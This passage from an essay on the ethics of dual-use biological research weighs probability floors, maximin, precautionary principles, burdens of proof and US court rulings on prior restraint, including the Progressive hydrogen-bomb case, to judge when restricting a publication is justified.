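Selgelid observes that people will set the floor at different levels depending on how averse they are to risk, and the theory gives no way to decide who is right. A floor can also lead us to ignore a large risk made up of many small ones. Suppose the floor is one in a million, and 10,000 papers each add a one-in-two-million chance of a catastrophe that kills 10 million people. Each paper falls below the floor, but together they create a chance of about 0.5%, or roughly 50,000 expected deaths. A floor is also no use for speculative harms, because nobody can tell whether their probability is above or below it.

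The philosopher Christian Munthe (2019) raises a more basic objection in *The Black Hole Challenge*. He points out that people worry about remote catastrophes because the harm would be so vast, and dismissing them because they are uncertain goes directly against that reason. Requiring a minimum quality of evidence doesn't help much either, since someone then has to decide how much to spend on getting evidence, which was the original problem.

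### Munthe's black hole

Munthe worries that people will have no reason to stop investigating remote dangers. He uses "existential risk" to mean a gap in knowledge that includes at least a vague chance of some ultimate harm, such as the end of humanity. With so much at stake, it always seems worth spending more to find out how real the danger is. Each existential risk therefore acts like a black hole, absorbing time and money that people would otherwise spend on, say, clean drinking water or antibiotic resistance.

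Munthe compares this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a slim chance of eternal damnation makes it prudent to practise religion. Why, he asks, don't people who give priority to existential risks also attend mass? The mathematician Olle Häggström, who takes these risks seriously, had three replies:

- Religions give incompatible instructions for avoiding damnation, so the wager doesn't support any particular action. Munthe answers that there are also many incompatible ways to spend everything on preventing catastrophe.
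- Religious claims have much weaker support than the scenarios that worry scientists. Munthe regards this as another arbitrary floor.
- Those who worry about existential risks want only a moderate amount of research into them. Munthe asks what justifies the moderation, if the stakes are as high as they say.

Häggström's second reply seems better than Munthe allows. Only some catastrophic scenarios are supported by a mechanism and a record of smaller events, and a person can give those more weight without setting a minimum probability. The black hole problem is also less serious if the harm is vast but finite. The first million dollars spent on a danger usually reduces it more than the hundredth million does, so at some point the money will do more good elsewhere. But that may mean spending it on another existential risk, and a long enough list of these could still leave nothing for drinking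 water.

Munthe proposes two ways to decide how much to investigate a new technology before using it. One depends on finding an option that is "good enough". Ten policies might range from using the technology immediately to never using it, with more and more investigation in between. If a policy in the middle is good enough, a less cautious one is irresponsible and a more cautious one is hard to justify. Munthe admits that he hasn't worked out what makes an option good enough. He has slightly more hope for his other proposal, which is to set end points and exit points before the investigation starts. People are reluctant to begin a project with no clear end, and once they have begun one they tend to find reasons to continue.

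A journal could limit its investigations without much trouble. It might allow eight weeks and two outside specialists for a security review, then decide based on what it knows by then. Eight weeks is arbitrary, and Munthe accepts some arbitrariness here. But a time limit is easier to defend than a minimum probability, because it doesn't require anyone to treat a small risk as no risk.

### Should we just avoid the worst case?

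People who agree on the probabilities may still disagree about whether expected deaths are the right thing to minimise. Selgelid imagines a die roll in which you pay $100,000 if it lands on six and win $20,001 on any other number. On average you gain 83 cents a throw. Almost nobody without millions to spare would play, because of the one-in-six chance of losing something like a house. Someone who could play thousands of times might reasonably count on the average, but humanity can't repeat a gamble on a pandemic thousands of times.

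The cautious alternative, *maximin*, is to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Selgelid compares maximin with expected value using hypothetical figures for gain-of-function research on bird flu. Without the research, there is a 10% chance of a natural pandemic that kills 100 million people, or 10 million expected deaths. With the research, better control measures reduce the expected deaths from a natural pandemic to 7 million, but laboratory accidents and misuse add 2.66 million, for a total of 9.66 million. An official who goes by expected value should therefore approve the research, but one who goes by maximin should refuse it, because its worst outcome is 2.5 billion deaths, compared with 100 million without it.

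Maximin has serious faults as a general policy. Selgelid describes a study that is very likely to bring enormous benefits. Its worst outcome is extremely improbable and only slightly worse than the worst outcome of doing nothing. Maximin would still rule the study out, because it ignores probabilities, lost benefits, and how much worse one disaster is than another.

Maximin isn't even reliably cautious. For the invented paper from the table, in the case where most of its information is new, the worst outcome is an attack that kills 10 million people whether or not the paper is published, since the attacker might succeed without it. If publication saves its 100 lives even when there is an attack, publishing has the slightly better worst case. An editor who followed maximin would therefore publish, no matter how much the paper raised the probability of an attack.

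Selgelid thinks both rules express legitimate aims, and adds a third rule, *maximax*, which is to choose the option with the best possible outcome. People who buy lottery tickets behave this way, and perhaps some funders of blue-sky research do too. How much each aim should count depends on the situation. Avoiding the worst case may matter most when the stakes are high, and expected value when the stakes are low or the gamble will be repeated many times. Selgelid doubts that philosophers can settle which attitude to risk is right, and argues that in a democracy policy should reflect the public's attitudes.

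Selgelid proposes eight considerations for judging gain-of-function research, rather than a formula. They are how important the research question is, how likely the study is to answer it and do more good than harm, how far researchers have reduced the risks, how manageable the remaining risks are, how fairly the risks and benefits are shared, whether decisions reflect the public's values, how good the evidence is, and how far other countries accept the work. A study does better or worse on each consideration rather than passing or failing, and strength on one can make up for weakness on another.

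This captures things that expected deaths leave out. Comparing 9.66 million deaths with 10 million doesn't account for who dies, and people in a country with weak hospitals could bear much of the risk while receiving few of the vaccines. Selgelid also argues that censoring a study needs stronger grounds than declining to fund it, because censorship interferes directly with academic freedom and speech. The break-even formula can include this if B counts the harm done by the restriction itself, in which case the same danger might justify refusing a grant but not banning a publication.

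The framework's weakness is that it gives no weights to its eight considerations, so two reviewers could agree about a study on all of them and still disagree about whether to fund it. Selgelid accepts this. People most want a threshold for cases in the middle of the range, but he says these will need difficult judgements and may have no clear right answer.

Douglas keeps a larger role for expected value. He accepts that it may be wrong in some cases, because it counts a harm that somebody else commits as if the scientist had caused it, and gives no extra weight to avoiding large losses. But he suggests using it as a default, so that anyone who departs from it has to give a reason. The departure can also go into the calculation as a weight w on the harm, which makes the threshold B/(wH). If the invented paper's information is mostly new, the expected harm is ten times the benefit. An editor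 who thinks scientists are only half as responsible for an attacker's crimes as for their own would set w to 1/2. The weighted harm would still be five times the benefit, so the editor should withhold the information.

### Working with made-up numbers

A single figure such as 1 in 10,000, calculated as 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.02, implies more precision than anyone's knowledge supports. If each factor could be three times too high or too low, the product could be wrong by a factor of 27 in either direction. The 1,000 expected deaths could then be anything from 37 to 27,000, a range that includes the break-even value of 100.

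Estimates of misuse depend on guesses about unknown people, and *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* points out that they usually don't specify the destructive capability or the period. The period matters because a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year becomes about 1 in 1,000 over a decade. Miller and Selgelid add that attackers respond to what defenders do, so the probability can change once people act on it.

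Even for laboratory accidents, which leave records, estimates of the risk differ by a factor of more than three million. According to a summary of the dispute that Selgelid quotes, Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby estimated a 0.01% to 0.1% chance per laboratory-year of causing a pandemic. Ron Fouchier, who led one of the bird-flu studies, started from the same data, allowed for his laboratory's special precautions, and estimated one pandemic every 33 billion years.

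In Selgelid's hypothetical example, the research is expected to save 3 million lives and cause 2.66 million deaths. If the man-made pandemics were only 13% more likely, the research would be expected to cause more deaths than it prevents. Nobody can estimate the chance of an accident or an attack that accurately.

A range shows uncertainty better than a single figure, provided that readers can see how the analyst built it. Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy hired by the US government to assess gain-of-function research, put the chance that an accident with such work in the United States would cause a global pandemic at between 0.002% and 0.1% a year. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* doubles this to include misuse, which Gryphon considered about as serious, then multiplies by four to cover the whole world, assuming that a quarter of the work takes place in the United States.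 This gives a global risk of 0.016% to 0.8% a year. A reader who thinks that half the work takes place in the United States can halve that estimate.

Even a range this wide is enough to judge some research. Gryphon estimated that a laboratory outbreak of naturally occurring flu could kill between 4 million and 80 million people. If these pandemics were about as deadly, they would cause an expected 640 to 640,000 deaths a year. A field that saved fewer than 640 lives a year would be expected to cause more deaths than it prevented, even on the lowest estimate. The opposite would be true of a field that saved more than 640,000, even on the highest. For any field in between, the answer depends on which estimates one believes.

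The lives saved are harder to estimate than the lives at risk. Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research*, note that Gryphon quantified the risk of accidents and some security risks, but not the benefits or the danger from published information. Analysts can at least list what would have to go wrong for an accident to happen, but they often don't know what benefits are possible. Critics faulted the paper on the reconstructed 1918 flu virus for promising vague future benefits, yet the researchers later said that the work had helped in managing the 2009 flu pandemic. An editor in 2005 couldn't have included that use when estimating the benefits.

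Imperiale and Casadevall (2018), who served on the NSABB for nine years, start from the same difficulty in *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*. They conclude that nobody can measure the value of research when the decision is made. They would let the importance of the scientific question determine how much risk is acceptable. Finding out whether an animal virus could spread among mammals might justify a dangerous experiment, while giving HIV a new way to spread would not. In effect, they judge B first and then ask how large Δp may be. But an experiment might not answer the question it addresses, however important, and Selgelid rightly considers the question's importance separately from the experiment's chance of answering it.

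Farquhar and colleagues propose estimating a project's expected harm, converting it to money and adding it to the cost of the grant, either through compulsory insurance or through a charge set by a central body. Grant reviewers, who already compare projects with vague benefits, would then judge whether the science was worth the full cost, instead of weighing harm against benefit directly. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a project has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 10 million people, and that the central body values a life at $5 million. The expected harm is 10 deaths, so the charge would add $50 million to the cost of the project, which few projects could justify. Farquhar and colleagues concede that no insurer could cover a global pandemic. Their proposal also still needs an estimate of the risk, and for misuse that estimate may be little more than a guess.

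They argue that an explicit guess is still better than a hidden one, partly because writing it down can reduce bias. An editor who publishes without calculating has implicitly judged the risk to be below the break-even value, and nobody can check that judgement. Douglas adds that if people are known to underestimate extreme disasters, they can correct for this by giving those outcomes extra weight.

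Break-even values reduce how much people have to agree on. In the case of the invented paper, specialists might disagree about the chance that a capable malicious actor exists, with estimates from 0.1% to 5%. If the paper would raise the actor's chance of success by two percentage points, the expected deaths are between 100 and 5,000. Withholding the paper at least breaks even on every estimate, so the specialists don't need to resolve their disagreement. If the paper would raise the chance of success by only 0.1 points, the expected deaths are between 5 and 250, and the editor needs to know whether the chance that such an actor exists is above or below 2%. That is still hard to find out, but it is a much narrower question than how dangerous the paper is.

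## Does precaution lower the evidence needed, and who must supply it?

An editor can use a break-even probability only by comparing it with an estimate of how likely the harm is. If the harm is speculative, specialists may not know its likelihood even to within a factor of a thousand, but the editor still has to decide. The usual advice for such cases is the precautionary principle, which people generally take to mean that officials may act against a serious danger before anyone has proved that it exists.

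In a chapter of Rappert and Selgelid's *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics* (2013), the philosopher Steve Clarke traces the precautionary principle to Sweden and West Germany in the late 1960s. He finds at least 20 versions, which have little in common except their history and a preference for caution. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The Wingspread Statement of 1998 also puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a risky activity. The most demanding of these three is a 1994 declaration from a European conference called Seas at Risk. Under it, if the worst case is serious enough, "even a small amount of doubt" about an activity's safety is sufficient to stop it.

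### Steel's tripod

The philosopher Daniel Steel proposed a way to compare these versions in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014). As Munthe (2020) explains in *Precautionary Principle*, Steel treats every version as a tripod made up of a knowledge condition (how much people must know about the danger), a harm condition (how bad the harm must be) and a recommended precaution (what they should do if the activity meets both conditions).

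The knowledge condition of a precautionary rule determines whether speculative harm is enough to trigger the rule or the harm must be probable. Suppose journal editors had to hold a paper back for six months if there was enough evidence that it could help someone kill thousands of people. If "enough" means only that nothing rules the harm out, the rule covers nearly every paper on infectious disease. If it means credible evidence, someone has to identify something specific about the paper, such as that it removes an obstacle that has defeated past attackers. If it means that an attack is probable, the rule covers almost nothing, because evidence about attackers' plans is usually secret or doesn't exist.

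A chemical pollutant can do harm without anyone wanting it to, but a paper is misused only if it reaches a reader who is both willing and able to misuse it. There can be excellent evidence that a result is dangerous but no evidence that such a reader exists. A knowledge condition for dual-use research should therefore specify whether it concerns the danger of the result or the existence of such a reader, which most conditions leave unclear.

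Munthe distinguishes a weak idea of precaution from a strong one. The weak idea is that acting on weak evidence may be acceptable when much is at stake, which lowers the amount of evidence needed for a restriction. The strong idea is that there is reason to prevent an activity that may do great harm unless someone has shown that its risks are not too serious. This also changes who must supply the evidence, and a person could accept the lower standard of evidence without accepting that shift in responsibility.

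### Two principles for dual-use research

Two versions of the precautionary principle are about dual-use research. The one Frida Kuhlau and colleagues proposed in 2011 requires scientists to take precautions that "meet the concern" whenever "serious and credible concern exists" that legitimate work in the life sciences threatens human health and security. The bioethicist David Resnik's version, which Selgelid quotes, calls for "reasonable measures" to avoid, minimise or mitigate harms that are "plausible and serious".

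| Version | Knowledge condition | Harm condition | Recommended precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration | Evidence may fall short of full scientific certainty | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Don't postpone cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread Statement | Cause and effect may not be fully established | Harm to the environment or human health | Take precautions, with the burden of proof on the proponent |
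| Seas at Risk declaration | A small amount of doubt about safety | A serious enough worst case | Stop the activity |
| Kuhlau and colleagues | Serious and credible concern | Harm to human health and security | Scientists take measures that meet the concern |
| Resnik | The harm is plausible | The harm is serious | Reasonable measures to avoid, minimise or mitigate it |

Resnik seems to ask for less evidence than Kuhlau and colleagues, since his word "plausible" is weaker than their "credible", but he makes up for this by asking only for reasonable measures. Kuhlau and colleagues use "serious" to describe the concern and not the harm, so a credible threat to a handful of people might qualify. They also put no limit on the precautions.

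Both principles would apply to the invented paper on a hospital test that misses one strain of a dangerous bacterium. Specialists agree that the paper could delay the discovery of an outbreak, so the harm is plausible and the concern is probably credible. Resnik would consider warning the manufacturers and publishing on a fixed date a reasonable measure. The principle proposed by Kuhlau and colleagues could support either that plan or withholding the paper until every hospital has a new test.

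### Does cost-benefit analysis already cover this?

Clarke objects to this vagueness and tries three readings of the Kuhlau principle. On the first, serious risks call for serious remedies. That is true, but ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which weighs expected harm against expected benefit, implies the same. On the second, the principle reminds scientists to include the risk of misuse in their calculations, which Clarke says would be useful only if they tend to leave it out. The Rio Declaration was meant as such a reminder, because some officials had ignored any cost that science hadn't fully established. On the third, no research may proceed until the researchers have answered every concern, whatever the benefits, and Clarke sees no reason to accept that.

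The second reading is easier to defend than Clarke suggests. In a footnote, he gives two reasons to think that scientists do neglect misuse. Douglas points to a tradition in science of denying responsibility for how others use knowledge, and Selgelid points to a history of biologists and bioethicists ignoring the dual-use potential of genetics.

Clarke's view faces a harder test when nobody has a usable probability. He points out that most decisions mix known odds with guesswork. An insurer can't foresee everything that might happen to a house, and a surgeon can't give exact odds for a particular patient, yet both make estimates. But insurers can work from thousands of past claims and surgeons from past operations, while there is no comparable record of misuse.

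Suppose that publishing a paper would save 100 lives and that an attack would kill a million people. The most relaxed specialist puts the added chance of an attack at one in a million, and the most alarmed puts it at one in a hundred. The expected deaths are therefore either 1 or 10,000. The editor could combine the two estimates in several ways:

- The ordinary average is about one in 200, which gives 5,000 expected deaths. The editor should withhold the paper.
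- The geometric mean, which is halfway between the estimates in orders of magnitude, is one in 10,000. That gives 100 expected deaths, exactly as many as the lives saved.
- An editor who leaves out any harm that nobody can estimate counts no deaths, and publishes.

Someone who strictly follows expected value would use the ordinary average of the estimates. But nearly all of the 5,000 deaths come from the alarmed specialist's figure, so that specialist effectively decides the result, even if the figure is little more than a guess. Cost-benefit analysis doesn't determine how much weight to give a guess. The weak form of precaution rules out treating the harm as zero merely because nobody can estimate it, but it doesn't provide a better estimate. Clarke is right that precaution reveals no danger that a careful analyst would have missed, but analysts who can't assign that danger a probability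 still need a rule for how to respond.

Munthe adds that standard analysis compares a fixed set of options using whatever information is available. In practice, people can nearly always delay the decision and find out more, and much precautionary policy consists of doing this. A careful cost-benefit analyst would also include delay among the options, but only if someone had thought of it.

### Does precaution forbid everything?

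The best-known objection to the strong idea is that it contradicts itself. Clarke gives the example of a country running short of energy. Nuclear plants might have an accident, fossil fuel plants would worsen climate change, and using less energy could cause social unrest. If a little doubt about safety is enough to rule out an option, all three are ruled out, and the country has no other options.

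If scientists refuse to work on a vaccine because somebody might misuse the results, people will go on dying of the disease. *Dual-Use Research Debates and Public Health* points out that medicine's rule to do no harm gives no clear answer here, since both promoting research and preventing it can do harm.

People often miss the contradiction because they apply the principle to one option at a time, usually the one whose dangers are easiest to picture. After the September 2001 attacks, many Americans drove instead of flying. Clarke cites an estimate that this caused 350 extra road deaths in the last three months of the year, more than the 266 passengers and crew who died on the four hijacked planes.

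Defenders of the precautionary principle can limit it to dangers above some level of likelihood or severity, which Clarke calls a "Goldilocks strategy". If the level is too low, the contradictions return, and if it is too high, the principle no longer covers the dangers that first worried people. Selgelid adds that even a well-chosen level may not help, because both doing the research and not doing it could carry a risk of catastrophe above that level.

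Munthe replies that the objection defeats only some versions of the principle. Precaution has drawbacks, as does the lack of it, and a sound principle has to balance them. It also has to be what Steel calls proportional and effective. One way to meet these demands is to apply the same test to the precaution as to the research. If there is credible evidence that a paper would help attackers, and only a vague hope that it would lead to a vaccine, a principle that requires credible evidence counts against publishing but not against withholding, so it does not contradict itself.

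The difficult cases are those in which both dangers are credible. Even then, the principle contradicts itself only if the precaution is to abstain. If the precaution is a three-month review, the reviewers can look into both dangers at once. Clarke makes the related point that the word "dilemma" suggests exactly two options. A company with several candidate drugs whose risks and benefits overlap would do better to compare them all than to decide separately whether to go ahead with each one.

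Sometimes there are only two options, and no review will reveal anything more. Decision-makers can then only compare the drawbacks and benefits as well as possible, as Clarke recommends.

### Who has to prove what?

Brian Rappert, who studies decisions about security-related technology, observes in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* that debates about dual-use research start by expecting anyone who fears misuse to substantiate the risk, while most people assume the benefits. He contrasts this with counter-terrorism. After September 2001, governments justified wars and domestic security measures by pointing to attacks that were unlikely but would be terrible. Similar uncertainty about research could have led to sweeping restrictions but did not.

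Michael Osterholm and David Relman, two former members of the NSABB, wanted the opposite presumption in the bird-flu dispute. As Rappert reports, they argued that the possible harm, a catastrophic human pandemic, was so grave and the benefits so unclear that one of the two papers needed censoring. Their argument would have been much weaker if the benefits had been clear. In effect, they refused to give the benefits the exemption from scrutiny that Rappert describes, which seems fair however large the harm is.

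A separate argument for presuming against publication when the harm could be enormous is that an editor can later publish a paper that was wrongly withheld, but can't take back one that was wrongly published. Some patients may die during the delay, however. The argument is a good reason to start with caution, but it supports only a temporary restriction, because it relies on the editor being able to publish later.

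Germany's national ethics council, the Deutscher Ethikrat, applied the precautionary principle to DURC in a 2014 report. It called for a law requiring researchers to report to a central committee before beginning certain lines of work. *Taking Stock of Security Concerns Related to Synthetic Biology* interprets this use of the principle as placing the burden of proof on scientists, who would have to show that the research should go ahead and that they are carrying it out responsibly.

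The weight of that burden depends on the standard of proof. Scientists can show that they have considered safer methods and limited access to dangerous details, but they can't prove that nobody will ever misuse a result. Officials are no better able to prove that somebody will. *Prevention of the Development or Use of Biological Weapons* observes that it is hard to know how people might misuse a piece of knowledge without extraordinary insight into their minds and plans. Requiring proof would therefore decide every case in advance, against whoever bears the burden.

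It makes more sense to split the burden of proof according to what each side can find out. Researchers should have to show what their result adds to public knowledge, how it would be useful, and why a safer study wouldn't be enough. Security officials should have to say what they know about people who might misuse it, in confidence if necessary, because most scientists can't see classified information. If neither side knows anything about possible attackers, the decision has to rest on how dangerous the result is and how much harm the restriction would do.

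### A sliding scale

Munthe thinks a theory of precaution should work by degrees, which suggests that the more severe a restriction is, the more evidence it needs. Public health already works roughly like this. Selgelid notes that ethical frameworks in that field allow quarantine only when the consequences would otherwise be severe and there is evidence that it will work, and that they prefer the least restrictive measure that achieves the goal.

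The invented paper shows why the scale makes sense. Publishing saves 100 lives, and the expected deaths are 1 if the relaxed specialist is right and 10,000 if the alarmed one is. Let q be the editor's degree of belief that the alarmed specialist is right. Publishing then gains 99 lives on balance if the fear is unfounded and loses 9,900 if it is well founded. Withholding the paper for ever is better than publishing it if

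$$9{,}900\,q > 99\,(1-q), \quad \text{or} \quad q > 1\%.$$

Now suppose that the editor could instead wait three months while specialists find out who is right, and that the wait would cost five lives if the paper turned out to be safe. Waiting is better than publishing immediately if

$$9{,}900\,q > 5\,(1-q), \quad \text{or} \quad q > 0.05\%.$$

The editor needs about a twentieth as much suspicion to justify the delay as to justify the ban. These thresholds depend on how much would be lost under each measure if the fear turned out to be wrong, not on the value of q, which is itself a guess.

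The threshold for waiting also depends on how likely the specialists are to settle the question during the delay. If they have only a one-in-ten chance, and the editor publishes when they fail, the threshold rises to about 0.5%. If they have a one-in-fifty chance, it rises to about 2.5%, and waiting needs stronger suspicion than a permanent ban does.

A rough scale follows for research whose misuse could kill very many people. A plausible mechanism is enough for a review. A delay needs some credible evidence about this particular result, as well as a question that specialists have a fair chance of answering in the time. Redaction or limited access needs credible evidence that the withheld details would make a real difference to an attacker. A ban on the work, or on publishing it at all, needs all of this and good reason to think that people who want to misuse the result exist or will exist,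 and that nothing milder would work. (The order isn't strict, since a long delay can do more damage than a small redaction.)

### When mild measures add up

The main weakness of a sliding scale is that it makes mild measures easy to justify. Delaying one worrying paper causes only five deaths. If an agency delays 1,000 papers and one of them is dangerous, the delays cause about 5,000 deaths and prevent 9,900. If it delays 10,000 papers to catch the same one, the delays cause about 50,000 deaths and still prevent 9,900. So justifying even a short delay takes more than the possibility of harm.

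Reviews burden researchers much less than delays do, but the burden adds up. If 10,000 projects each spend 20 hours on a security review, the total is 200,000 hours, or more than a hundred years of one person's working time. *Dual-Use Research Debates and Public Health* warns that tighter regulation can make research on officially listed pathogens harder and more expensive, and this is often the research that leads to vaccines against them. Screening every project quickly and fully reviewing only a few avoids much of this burden.

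Some of the harm from precaution is hard to see because scientists quietly avoid a subject. In a 2007 survey of American scientists with an interest in the life sciences, which Rappert describes, nearly one in six respondents had changed what research they did, whom they worked with, or how they communicated it because they worried about bioterrorism. Only 16% of those surveyed completed the questionnaire, so worried scientists may be overrepresented. Some of the changes may also have been sensible. Still, the survey suggests that counting only the papers journals reject would miss much of precaution's effect, good or bad.

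### How to censor rarely

Another danger is that a government with the power to censor in an emergency will start to use it routinely. Evans, Selgelid and Simpson (2022), in *Reconciling Regulation with Scientific Autonomy in Dual-use Research*, try to design institutions that would prevent this. They think censorship is sometimes justified, for instance if a laboratory found an easy way to make a pathogen as contagious, deadly and untreatable as smallpox. But they don't want regulators to censor whenever expected harm seems to exceed expected benefit. Repressive governments also defend censorship by saying the speech is dangerous.

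Honest regulators have skewed incentives too. Because the public would blame them for an attack but wouldn't thank them for a vaccine fifteen years later, they will tend to overestimate the harm and underestimate the benefit. Scientists who can't predict a regulator's decisions will then avoid some harmless projects as well as the dangerous ones. Evans and colleagues think that requiring regulators to produce compelling evidence before they censor anything would only postpone the problem, since scientists still wouldn't know whether such evidence would appear.

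Evans and colleagues first propose making regulators more independent of both short-term electoral pressure and incentives to exaggerate danger. The NIH coordinates the NSABB and can shape its membership, but it also funds some of the research on which the board advises. In 2014 it dismissed the board's remaining original members, just as worries about the safety of gain-of-function research were growing. Independence would help, but it wouldn't remove the fear of blame, because an independent board would face the same public inquiry after an attack.

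The second proposal is a sliding scale for the review itself, borrowed from American free-speech law. Regulators would have to meet a stricter standard to suppress information than to withdraw funding. The most intrusive measures would have to serve a compelling interest, such as preventing a serious pandemic, be narrowly tailored to it, and restrict research no more than necessary. Keeping the botulism bacterium's genetic details secret until someone found an antitoxin would be easier to justify than a permanent ban, because it is more like a limit on when scientists may publish.

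Their third proposal limits the kinds of danger that count. The philosopher Thomas Scanlon argued that a government may ban instructions for making bombs from household materials, but not speech that advocates revolution, even if both bans would prevent the same amount of violence. The second ban treats citizens as unfit to judge ideas for themselves, and they could reasonably reject it. Similarly, a regulator could suppress data that would help someone start a pandemic, but not findings that are merely inconvenient. Evans and colleagues mention officials at the US Environmental Protection Agency who tried in 2003 to suppress data on the human causes of climate change.

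In Steel's terms, these proposals make the harm condition and the recommended precaution much more precise but leave the knowledge condition vague. Evans and colleagues think censorship can be justified when there is a "non-negligible likelihood" of catastrophe, which could mean one in a hundred or one in a million. Under these proposals, a regulator can't cite political embarrassment as a danger but can still exaggerate the chance of a pandemic. Requiring regulators to record their evidence about both the result and its possible users would at least give a court or a later board something to check.

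Those who would restrict research should also need evidence that the restriction will work. Evans and colleagues concede that scientists can easily post results online and that rivals in other countries may publish first. They argue that even imperfect censorship could be worthwhile if billions of lives were at stake, and that classified laboratories have done productive science, although researchers there may give up patents and public credit. This is reasonable for the very worst cases. For lesser dangers, it makes little sense to suppress a paper that would be on a foreign server within a month, however strong the evidence that it could do harm.

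## When may a government forbid publication?

An editor can decline a paper that seems too dangerous, but a government that wants to stop an unwilling author usually has to persuade a judge. In the United States, it also has to show that the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and of the press, allows the ban. American judges have disagreed for a century about how likely and how imminent a harm must be before the government may punish or prevent speech. The leading cases are about leaflets, political parties and newspapers, but a lawyer would use the same tests to argue about a dangerous scientific paper.

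### Four tests

In *Schenck v. United States* (1919), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld convictions over a leaflet against conscription in the First World War. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that the question was whether the words created "a clear and present danger" of an evil that Congress has a right to prevent. The word "present" seems to rule out a danger many years away, however grave. At first the Court didn't apply the test very strictly. It upheld the convictions over a leaflet that Chief Justice Fred Vinson later called an "insubstantial gesture toward insubordination" in *Dennis v. United States* (1951).

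*Dennis* replaced that minimum with a sliding scale. The government had prosecuted the leaders of the American Communist Party for conspiring to advocate its violent overthrow. Judge Learned Hand upheld their convictions in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *United States v. Dennis et al* (1950). Hand wrote that judges must ask whether the "gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability" justifies as much interference with speech as it takes to avoid the danger. Let G be the gravity of the evil, p the probability that the speech will bring it about, and R the harm done by the repression. The government may then act when

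$$p \times G > R, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p > \frac{R}{G}.$$

This is the break-even probability again, with the harm of censorship replacing the benefit of publishing. Under this rule, a grave enough evil would justify forbidding publication, however unlikely that evil is.

Hand deliberately wrote "improbability" instead of "remoteness". He argued that if two evils are equally probable, it would be irrational to tolerate one merely because it will come later, unless we are indifferent to "those who come after us". Delay matters only because something may weaken the effect of the speech in the meantime, and because guesses about the distant future are less reliable.

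When the case reached the Supreme Court, Vinson adopted Hand's formula in an opinion for four of the eight justices who took part. He added that a government need not wait until "the putsch is about to be executed", and that even a doomed revolt would do enough damage to be worth preventing. Neither judge estimated how likely a revolt was. Hand described the Berlin blockade and the Communist parties of Western Europe, and concluded that the danger was probable enough. The formula is therefore risky in a courtroom, because a frightened judge can assume a high probability that nobody can check.

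The U.S. Supreme Court returned to a fixed minimum in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). Ohio had convicted a Ku Klux Klan leader of advocating crime and violence as a means of political reform. Under the Court's rule, which the National Constitution Center's *Brandenburg v. Ohio* reproduces, a state may punish advocacy of force only if the speaker means to bring about "imminent lawless action" and is likely to succeed. The rule therefore protects a speech that might cause a war in ten years, however terrible the war would be.

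All these cases were about punishing people for what they had already said or planned to advocate. Prior restraints, which forbid publication in advance, face an even stricter standard. In 1931 the U.S. Supreme Court suggested that a government could stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime, but it treated this as a rare exception. The Nixon administration later tried to stop two newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American decisions on Vietnam. The Court ruled against the administration by six votes to three in *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971).

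In its joint opinion, the Court held little more than that the government had not met its "heavy burden", so the tests come from the justices' separate opinions. William Brennan rejected any restraint based on "surmise or conjecture" and wanted proof that publication would "inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause something comparable to endangering a troopship already at sea. Potter Stewart, joined by Byron White, could not say that disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". White was confident that publication would do substantial damage but still refused to forbid it, at least without a law from Congress authorising such orders.

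Brennan also thought judges should not have stopped the newspapers even for a few days while the courts examined the government's claims. If only expected deaths count, a short delay is much easier to justify than a permanent ban, but Brennan's rule does not allow that argument. The rule makes good sense for newspapers, because a government that could delay any story on mere suspicion could hold it back until it no longer mattered. Most scientific papers would lose less from a month's delay than news stories would.

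### The hydrogen bomb article

In February 1979 *The Progressive*, a magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, was preparing to publish "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It", an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland about how a hydrogen bomb works. The editors wanted to show that official secrecy gave Americans a false sense of security, and Morland said all the information came from unclassified sources. The managing editor sent a copy to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the technical details. Officials replied that parts of the article were secret and offered to help rewrite them. The magazine refused, and on 8 March the government sued.

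This time the government could rely on a statute, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which covers all data on the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons. The Act forbids people to disclose such data if they have "reason to believe" that someone will use it to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage. Judge Robert Warren ordered the magazine to hold the article while both sides prepared their evidence, then granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March.

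The magazine argued that other countries already had the information or could easily get it. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Warren (1979) accepted that some of it was public but found that the article also contained important concepts that were not. The physicist Hans Bethe had said much the same in a sworn statement for the government. Warren didn't consider the article a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many skilled people, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid false starts and get the bomb sooner. This was a sensible way to think about marginal risk, because a few years' delay can be valuable even if a secret is bound to come out.

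Warren was less careful about the standard of proof. He wrote in the opinion that the government had met the Pentagon Papers test of grave, direct, immediate and irreparable harm. In his formal findings, though, he wrote that publication "could materially reduce" the time certain countries needed to build the weapon, and four findings later that it "will result" in direct, immediate and irreparable damage. In his legal conclusions, he referred only to a "likelihood" of such damage and cited Stewart, who had written of damage that would "surely" result.

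An argument that Warren called the "disparity of risk" seems to have decided the case. Wrongly stopping the article would harm press freedom, but a later court could correct the mistake, whereas wrongly allowing it "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". Warren also thought the public didn't need the technical details to debate nuclear policy.

Warren's reasoning is much closer to Hand's sliding scale than to Stewart's near-certainty, and even closer to maximin, because he compared the worst result of publishing with the ordinary result of censorship and gave no probability for either. Many other things would have to go wrong before one more country getting the bomb early led to the annihilation of everybody.

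Warren also distinguished the Pentagon Papers case by saying that the government had then shown little more than possible embarrassment. That is hard to reconcile with White's confidence that publication would do substantial damage. The statute was a better basis for distinguishing the cases, because White had left open what should happen if Congress authorised an injunction.

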